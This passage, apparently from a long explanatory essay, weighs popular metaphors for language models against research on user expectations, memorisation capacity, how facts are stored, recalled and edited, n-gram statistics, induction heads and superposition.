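People preferred the professional before using the bot, but afterwards they gave higher ratings to a bot that had exceeded low expectations. Khadpe and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to a contrast effect, in which people judge a system by the gap between what they expected and what they got. The competence of the metaphor accounted for about 12% of the variation in willingness to keep using the bot, although the words used in the chats did not differ significantly between groups. In a follow-up with about 20 people per metaphor, the bot scored 4.42 for willingness to keep using it when described as a toddler and 3.35 when described as a trained professional. The scores for a middle schooler, a young student and a recent graduate fell in between.

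A person played the "bot", so these results concern how people judge a capable system, not how they cope with a language model's peculiar mistakes. The groups were small, and the experiment doesn't show what effect "autocomplete" or "database" would have, because all the metaphors were kinds of people. Participants who heard no metaphor expected nearly as much as those who heard the bot compared to a professional (2.99 against 3.10), so people in 2020 already had high expectations of chatbots.

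*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that a chat window makes a language model seem like a person, because users take turns with it as they do when they text friends, and its pauses look like thought. The paper notes that in January 2026 Claude's warning about mistakes appeared in the smallest type on the screen. It is a design argument and does not test whether another layout would change what users expect.

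### From one right answer to the next

A person who can solve college physics problems can almost certainly do primary-school sums. People who picture a language model as a mind may infer its abilities from one another in the same way. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied such inferences without mentioning any metaphor. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 sets of tasks that developers use to test models.

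For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For instance, a right answer about a television comedy did not change what they expected on arithmetic questions. The changes people did make were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict when they would occur.

Some of these inferences were wrong. In one case, people saw Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly work out what share of extra income a household spends. They became more confident that it could evaluate

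((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

which equals −3, but the model got it wrong. In another, the model kept track of which football players had swapped positions and then failed on an almost identically worded question. It also knew what Hume thought morality was based on, but could not pick out the clearly immoral act from two short scenarios.

When people misjudge what a model can do, a more capable model can be less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all kinds of math problems, and so get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

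To measure the problem in real models, the researchers scored people's confidence with the formula

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's confidence that it will be right. The number α sets how much a wrong answer matters. With α = 1, a person would use the model whenever they were at least 50% confident, and with α = 99 only when they were at least 99% confident. The researchers used BERT's predictions to stand in for people's confidence and adjusted the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

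Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold, 0.569. At 99% it had the lowest, 0.379, though the highest was only 0.392. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than the small models, but it also gave people more reason to be confident in cases where it would fail. The gap at the 99% threshold is small, and all eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The study did not vary how people pictured the models, so it shows how people generalise but not whether calling a model a mind makes them do so.

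### Forecasts and what happened

Some metaphors have led to testable predictions. In their 2020 paper about the octopus, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and looked at five continuations. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any model trained only to predict text. They reasoned, as in the octopus argument, that a system could not learn from text alone to link words to something outside the text, in this case numbers.

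The forecast failed within months. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented later in 2020, was trained only to predict text, but when its prompt included some worked examples, it correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so copying those lines could not explain most of GPT-3's correct answers.

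By the autumn of 2026, AI systems built on language models were solving problems that mathematicians had not solved. In September, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. According to OpenAI, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October. A day after the models found the proof, there was also a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

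These results largely refute the expectation that such systems will fail at sums. They test Bender and Koller's forecast less exactly, however, because developers now give models tools and further training after the initial training on text, so a defender could reply that none of these systems is a pure language model. That reply doesn't apply to GPT-3, which learned to add from text alone. Bender and Koller could still hold that text alone doesn't contain meaning, but they would have to accept that written sums contain enough regularity for a model to learn to add.

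People who picture a model as human-like have also been let down, usually because they expected too much. In the New York case Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer submitted a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. He told the judge he had thought ChatGPT was getting them from a source he could not reach himself, which fits the picture of a model as a database. But he had also asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, as one might ask a colleague, and relied on its answer. A colleague who had found a decision would normally know where it came from, but ChatGPT could produce a reassuring reply without checking anything. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

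Long conversations can mislead in a similar way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, although people might expect someone who has followed a discussion from the start to understand it better. The paper also argues that more consistent dialogue could strengthen the ELIZA effect, named after Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, in which people credit a program with more understanding than its workings justify.

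Freire and colleagues therefore separate what a system can be seen to do from claims about the capacities behind it. This distinction matters for mathematical results such as the proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The proof was new, so it could not have come from a lookup table, but it could have come from a general grasp of the subject, from recombining known techniques, or from making a very large number of attempts and reliably discarding the bad ones.

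Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. When Llama-2 failed to get −3, it may have had no method for working out such expressions, or one that didn't work on repeated minus signs.

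## Stored facts and memorised text

A complete lookup table needs an entry for every input. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models that researchers often study, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible 20-token prompts is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

No language model can store an answer to every sensible prompt, as Block's conversation machine does. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters. Most twenty-token prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sensible prompts, or more than ten billion for every parameter. Twenty tokens is about one sentence, and people often give models far longer prompts.

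A model could still store many facts and passages, and handle all other prompts in some other way.

### How much a model can memorise

One test for memorised text is to give a model the first half of a passage and see whether it writes the second half. Success isn't proof, however. As Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out, a model can complete a sum correctly without having seen it before. They measure memorisation by compression instead. Suppose a passage takes 100 bits to store with the help of a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language, and 30 bits with the help of the model under test. The second model has then memorised 70 bits of that passage. In symbols, the number of memorised bits is

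log₂ p(x) − log₂ q(x)

where p and q are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference model give to passage x. If the result is negative, it counts as zero.

To find the upper limit on memorisation, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, which had no pattern to learn. Each sequence held 704 bits. As they added sequences, the total memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

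At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. If each token takes two bits to store, the model has room for about 14 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of its training text, even if it stores nothing else.

Repetition affects what a model stores. Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with duplicates removed. Models trained on very small sets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, but those trained on large sets completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so their remaining successes came from general skill at prediction. This result doesn't show that models can't recite passages that ordinary training text repeats many times, such as famous speeches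 and software licences.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models store, rather than how much text. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote short biographies. These details, excluding the name, take about 48 bits per person. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, or one person's details in about 24 parameters. After 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. The biographies varied in wording, and a model that has learned such facts can answer questions like "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", so it has not simply stored sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

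The capacity figure depends on the experimental set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels. All these experiments used artificial data, so their results are only a rough guide to the capacity of commercial models.

Some facts have to be stored because they can't be inferred from anything else. Someone who knows only that a museum opened between 1500 and 2025 needs about 9 more bits of information to specify the year, and can't get them by reasoning. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions about such facts, from well known to very obscure. Across 93 models with published parameter counts, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the model's size. Newer models did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size, although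 small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. This difference would be expected if models store arbitrary facts individually but can compress skills into general methods. Li removed questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the relationship with size look more regular than it is.

### What the keys in an MLP layer match

MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer's computation as

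FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

This is the usual MLP computation on the vector x at one position, with the layer's two matrices treated as a memory. Each row of K is a key, and the same row of V is its value. The layer scores x against every key, f sets negative scores to zero, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by the resulting scores. If three keys score 3, 0.5 and −2, the output is 3v₁ + 0.5v₂.

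Here every input gets a score against every key, even if nobody has written that input before, whereas an ordinary table only checks whether an input equals a stored key. The model in this study, which was trained on Wikipedia articles, also had far too few keys to represent whole prompts, with 4,096 in each of its 16 layers, or 65,536 in total.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by picking 160 at random and collecting the 25 training passages that scored highest on each. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text that ended in "substitutes". A key in layer 13 responded to text that ended partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". One in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows, even ones with few words in common. The keys are therefore learned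 patterns that many different prompts can match.

A layer's output also differs from a table's because it combines many values. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single value.

The formula describes any MLP of this kind, including one that does arithmetic, so it is not evidence on its own that a layer stores facts. The evidence comes from what the keys and values represent, and it is weaker for the values. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next word of the passage that best matched its key at most 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but it means few of these pairs work as a simple rule such as "after this pattern, write this word". In the lower layers there was almost no match, perhaps because their vectors use a different code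 from the one that produces the final output.

### How a model recalls one fact

GPT-2 and GPT-J complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) analysed about 1,200 correctly completed prompts per model and found that the models recall such facts in three steps.

The first takes place at "Music", the last token of the subject. Nothing at this position can depend on the words "is owned by", because they come later. The early MLP layers add many facts about the company to the vector, regardless of which one the sentence will need. The researchers saw this by converting such vectors into scores for each word in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When they set the output of early MLP layers to zero, the share of top words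 related to the subject fell by about 88%. Removing attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%.

Next, attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt. Blocking this transfer lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35% to 45%.

In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position then read the subject's vector and extract the owner. Before this step, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average when words were ranked by the subject's vector. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention output. Some heads also seem to store facts themselves. In about 30% of these extractions in GPT-2, a head's parameters linked the subject directly to the answer.

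The last step combines several contributions rather than looking up a single entry. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in the language model Pythia-2.8b. Some heads read the subject and raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Other heads read the relation and raised the scores of countries in general, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Some heads did both, and MLP layers also promoted countries. "Italy" scored highest because it was the only word that both kinds of contribution supported. If each kind added 2 points, "Italy" would have 4, while "Rome" and "Spain" would have 2 each.

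A table with an entry for "Colosseum, country" would return only the answer, but the model's mechanism also promotes two predictable types of wrong answer. Chughtai and colleagues found both among the model's high-scoring words. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for instance, one attention head promoted "basketball".

The roles of MLP and attention layers may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of experiment on several model families. Early MLP layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, as in the earlier research, but early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern as Qwen, but it was built on a Qwen model, so it isn't independent confirmation. One test also conflicted with the Qwen result, because disrupting the early attention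 layers did little damage until the researchers removed those layers' output entirely.

### Rewriting a fact

If researchers know where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the location with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it usually no longer predicted "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its original value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position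 came from MLP layers.

They then wrote new facts into a single MLP layer. Their method, ROME, treats the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the key k\* that the layer computes for "Space Needle", finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*. The change has little effect on keys unlike k\*, so most other facts should remain unchanged.

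Meng and colleagues tested this on 7,500 false statements. After practically every edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The same was true for 96% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable 75% of the time, down from 78% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, although the edit had not mentioned vaccines.

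The rewording result is strong evidence against the idea that the model looks up answers in a table of whole prompts. In such a table, changing the answer to one prompt would not change the answers to other wordings. The edit changed something that many prompts about the same subject share.

The edits are weaker evidence of where the original fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing for 652 facts in GPT-J. ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. If editing worked by overwriting the stored fact, it should have worked best in the layers where tracing found that fact. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

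Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and that an edit to one can override what the others contribute. Their result doesn't show that tracing is wrong, because tracing measures where information about a fact passes through the network, while editing finds places where researchers can change the answer. A successful edit therefore can't confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

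### Many facts in the same parameters

Researchers have recently studied how an MLP layer could hold as many facts as the capacity measurements imply, since using one neuron per fact would waste space. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues built layers that store many facts in the same parameters. When such a layer receives a key, it returns a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the one received. A query about the Space Needle would return mostly "Seattle", plus traces of the values for similar landmarks, which the researchers call cross-talk. The layer gives the right answer as long as the correct value outweighs the cross-talk.

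Garcia and colleagues proved that a layer of this kind can store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is as efficient as theory allows. However, attention passes on a slightly distorted key, so a transformer can use the layer reliably only if the correct value scores clearly higher than the others. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) also describes a trade-off between how many facts a layer holds and how well the rest of the transformer can use them.

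This kind of storage is more like the blurry JPEG than a table with separate entries. If two subjects have similar keys, cross-talk could make the model attribute one subject's details to the other, much as the photocopier gave three rooms the same area.

Garcia and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer to use a fixed MLP layer that stored facts about books and their authors. They then swapped in a layer holding a revised set of facts, without retraining the rest of the model. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines successful edits with undamaged facts, against 0.550 for the best existing method. But the design guaranteed that the facts were in the MLP layer, and nobody has shown that a full-size model keeps its facts in a part that researchers can replace this cleanly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without any MLP layers could store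 close to 2 bits per parameter, given enough exposures to the facts, so attention layers can hold facts as well.

### Why learning "A is B" may not teach "B is A"

A person who learns that the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle can usually also answer "What is the iconic landmark in Seattle?" A language model trained on a fact in one order may complete it in that order but not in reverse. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

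Key-value storage could explain why a model can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. During training on "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model learns to predict "Seattle" from the words before it. An MLP layer can do this with a key that matches "Space Needle" and a value that promotes "Seattle". When a prompt begins "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", the vector at "Seattle" doesn't match that key, so the layer doesn't retrieve the fact. The formula f(x · Kᵀ) · V compares the input only with the keys, with no step for finding a matching value and returning its key. Someone with a printed phone book could find a name by reading through all the numbers, but an MLP layer can't search its values this way.

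Meng and colleagues found that their edits also worked in only one direction. They needed separate edits to change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because ROME builds its key from the subject and its value from the answer, and so writes facts in one direction by design.

The limit applies to facts stored in the parameters. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention heads can locate "Seattle" and retrieve information from the words around it, so a model can often answer in either direction. A model can also learn both directions from training text that gives the fact in both orders, but this requires a second association, from "Seattle" to "Space Needle".

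## Word statistics and copying

Taken literally, the autocomplete and parrot metaphors imply that a language model predicts words using only statistics about which words follow which. An n-gram model works this way, so researchers can compare its predictions with a transformer's.

### Predicting by counting

An n-gram model gets the probability of the next word by dividing one count by another:

p(next word) = count(previous n − 1 words, then next word) / count(previous n − 1 words)

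Suppose "city in" occurs 200 times in a collection of text, followed 10 times by "Germany" and 6 times by "England". A 3-gram model gives "Germany" a probability of 10/200 = 0.05 and "England" 0.03. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows the weakness of this method with the prompt "London is the biggest city in". The model uses only the last two words, "city in", so with these counts it would rank "Germany" above "England".

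A longer run would include "London", but most long runs never occur in the collection, so there is nothing to count. A common remedy is back-off, which *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes as dropping the oldest word until the remaining run appears in the collection. N-gram models usually stop at about five words, but the one in *Infini-gram* (2024) covers a trillion tokens and can use runs of any length. Even so, a new sentence may match the collection only in its last few words.

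### How closely transformers match the counts

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measures how often counting rules pick the same next token as a transformer. Nguyen tested a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia. The rules use up to seven of the most recent tokens, and can skip a token or allow any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows that exact phrase, and another counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog".

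For each prediction on new text, Nguyen chose the rule, out of several hundred, whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's top token matched the transformer's 79% of the time on the stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

These figures overstate how well counting explains the models, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. A single back-off rule, fixed in advance, agreed with the transformer only 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia. Nguyen calls the rules a description and not an explanation, since the method gives no way to predict which rule will fit. Even with the best-fitting rules, an average of 27% of the probability on the stories and 39% on Wikipedia would have to move to other tokens to match the transformer.

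Later work by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, covered more models, with over 1,400 snapshots taken during training and sizes up to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three measures: how common a word is, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variation early in training. The share then fell, but it stayed at half or more even for the largest models.

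Larger models' predictions also match the statistics of short word sequences less closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 between 5-gram scores and the predictions of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

Agreement of this kind doesn't show that a transformer predicts by counting, because any good predictor will often agree with the counts when both reflect the same kind of text. After "thank", a program based on English grammar and a program that counts word pairs will both predict "you". Transformers are also not especially good at counting. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that they do worse than counting methods on text generated by n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities.

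The better evidence for the autocomplete metaphor comes from inside the models. A 2-gram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for a small set of a language model's parameters that could imitate a 2-gram model when nearly all the others were set to zero. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they found a set containing 0.17% of the parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The set was concentrated in the first MLP layer, and its error on each token had a correlation of 0.96 with that of a real 2-gram model. When they removed sets like this from full models, the models wrote incoherent text that repeated one common token. Removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect.

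The search can find a weaker version of such a set even in an untrained network, so part of the match may come from the search itself. But the ablation shows the trained model depends on these parameters. The full model's errors correlated at only 0.63 with the 2-gram model's, which suggests that these parameters make a first prediction from word-pair statistics and the rest of the network revises it.

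### Why "Markov chain" doesn't settle the question

The parrot phrase, read as a claim that language models are Markov chains, is formally true if each state is a whole context rather than a single word. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves this for every language model with a fixed context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once.

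Zekri and colleagues' smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens. The chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, one for each possible context of one to three tokens. From 011 it can move only to 110 or 111, because the model drops the oldest token and adds a new one. They trained a small transformer on a sequence in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even.

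One program could produce this sequence by storing the next digit for each of the eight three-digit contexts, and another by adding up the three digits. Both would be the same Markov chain because they would have the same transition probabilities.

Counting whole contexts could not produce these probabilities for a full-size model. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, while its training text had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

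### How a model copies from its prompt

Attention heads called induction heads help transformers use patterns that appear only in the prompt, which an n-gram model built from training text can't do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how these heads work.

A prompt might introduce a character called Zorb Quill and later repeat "Zorb". If each name is one token, the sequence is A B … A, and the model should continue with B.

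First, a head in an early layer attends from each position to the one just before it and adds information about that earlier token to the residual stream. The residual stream at "Quill" then contains the information that the previous token was "Zorb".

In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Zorb" produces a query that matches keys encoding "the token before this one was Zorb", so it attends mostly to "Quill". The head adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

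This normally takes at least two layers, because the second head uses the first head's output. Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture so that each key could combine information from a token and the token before it. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise made little use of earlier text, learned to use it, and larger models learned to do so earlier in training.

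To find induction heads, researchers show a model a run of random tokens twice. The tokens are unpredictable the first time, but the model can predict the repeat by copying. The run is almost certainly absent from the training text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹¹⁷ different runs of 25 tokens. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) gave such repeated runs to a transformer with a billion parameters. It correctly predicted the last token of the repeat 94% of the time.

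Those answers could not have come from a stored count or a memorised passage. Copying is a real mechanism in these models, and it follows a general rule that works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A model therefore does more than stitch together sequences from its training data, although the rule is simple and requires no knowledge of what A and B mean.

Interventions confirm that models rely on these heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had models learn artificial sequences from the prompt, then switched off all their induction heads. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

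Induction heads don't copy text alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight small models it examined, but removing the MLP layer next to the strongest head reduced copying at least about as much as removing the head. Models also form fewer induction heads if they have another way to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component had 4 induction heads in one test, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied random sequences better.

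### Sudden formation during training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference in error rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed during the same period, which is the first 1% to 2% of training for large models.

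The change also brought a new kind of mistake. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

When induction heads form depends on the training set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, could predict the timing closely from the length of the training passages and the number of passages per training step. Model size made no significant difference. In their experiments, induction heads formed only if pairs of tokens recurred often enough within a passage and the first token of a pair reliably predicted the second. Ordinary text repeats pairs often enough. In the text that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair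 that had already occurred in the same passage.

### Copying and learning from examples

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of what models learn from their prompts. In small models without MLP layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all of the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token. Their evidence for large models consisted of correlations and some suggestive cases. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head also worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number stood for a pair of categories (a month and an animal, or a colour and a fruit). At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, even though the words were different.

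Later work narrowed the proposal. "Learning from the prompt" can mean that predictions improve as a text goes on, which is what Olsson and colleagues measured. It can also mean that a model picks up a task from examples. For example, the correct continuation of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo", which the model cannot copy from the prompt because it does not appear there.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested how well 12 models learn tasks from examples. Performance depended mostly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads. The output of function-vector heads represents the task, and adding it to a run can make the model perform the task even when the examples are scrambled. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads hurt performance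 about as little as removing random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models, so much of the disagreement came from using "in-context learning" to name two different abilities.

Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that copying is a stepping stone to learning tasks. Şahin and colleagues tested whether a model needs that step. They trained a model as usual but ignored its errors on the 31.7% of tokens that completed a repeated pair. Partway through training, it scored 13% on repeated random tokens, against 94% for the ordinary model. A control model, for which they ignored errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, also scored about 94%.

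The model that had learned little copying was nearly as good as the ordinary model at learning tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that required new answers, it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers left out examples that happened to have the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. A model clearly doesn't need much copying to learn this kind of task, though copying may still play some part, since some weak induction heads formed and the main results come from one training run per method.

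Models can also copy without preserving the exact words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found heads that copy whole words, which often consist of several tokens (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025). When the next word to copy is "windowpane", a token-copying head attends to the word's first token, while a word-copying head attends to its last, where the model is more likely to have gathered information about the whole word. Removing the word-copying heads made models worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at exact copying.

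Removing the token-copying heads had the opposite effect. Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words. When asked to copy a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression. These models changed the words but kept most of the meaning, unlike a literal parrot, which would repeat the words without the meaning. The two kinds of copying were harder to separate in Pythia-6.9b, so the division may not be this clear in every model.

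## Concepts as directions in activation space

A model that copies a sentence in different words must carry something about meaning in its vectors, as well as spelling. Many researchers expect to find it in the form of directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature of a text, such as "in French" or "about a bridge", has its own direction in the model's activations. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. An activation h is then roughly a sum,

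h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is a vector of length 1 that gives a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength. For any one token, most of the strengths are zero.

### Reading a feature and adding one

Imagine a residual stream with two numbers per token instead of thousands, in which the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8). Researchers read the feature with a dot product, which means they multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. For the activation (3, 1), this gives

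0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

A linear probe does the same kind of calculation. To steer the model towards French, researchers add a multiple of the direction. Adding five units turns (3, 1) into (6, 5) and raises the reading by five, to 7.6.

Suppose that formal style has the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the direction for French. Its reading stays at 1.8 after the steering, so researchers can make the text more French without making it more formal.

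Neither of the two numbers stands for a single feature. The first goes up for both French text and formal text, which have no obvious connection. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

### More features than dimensions

In two dimensions, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other. Solar Open 2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the limit is 4,096, and a model trained on much of the web could use far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network might fit them in by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

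Three features could share two dimensions if their directions were 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. A layer that sets negative numbers to zero then recovers the right strengths. But if the first two features are both active with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and their readings are both 1, half the true strength, an error called interference.

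Superposition works best when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon.

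Interference is much milder in longer vectors. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 (1/√4,096), positive or negative. If 100 other features are active with strength 1, together they typically shift a reading by about 0.16, which is small compared with a true value of 1. If 4,000 were active, the shift would be about as large as the true value.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out. The number that responded to both French and formal text came from a vector with enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. It responded to both because the two features' directions didn't line up with the vector's two numbers.

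Researchers built sparse autoencoders to recover overlapping directions. The approach belongs to a family of methods called sparse coding. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) connects sparse coding to older questions about how brains encode information.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature found this way was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reported it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature also responded to the bridge's name in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. The features with the most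 similar directions included ones for Alcatraz, the 1906 San Francisco earthquake and the film *Vertigo*, which is set in the city.

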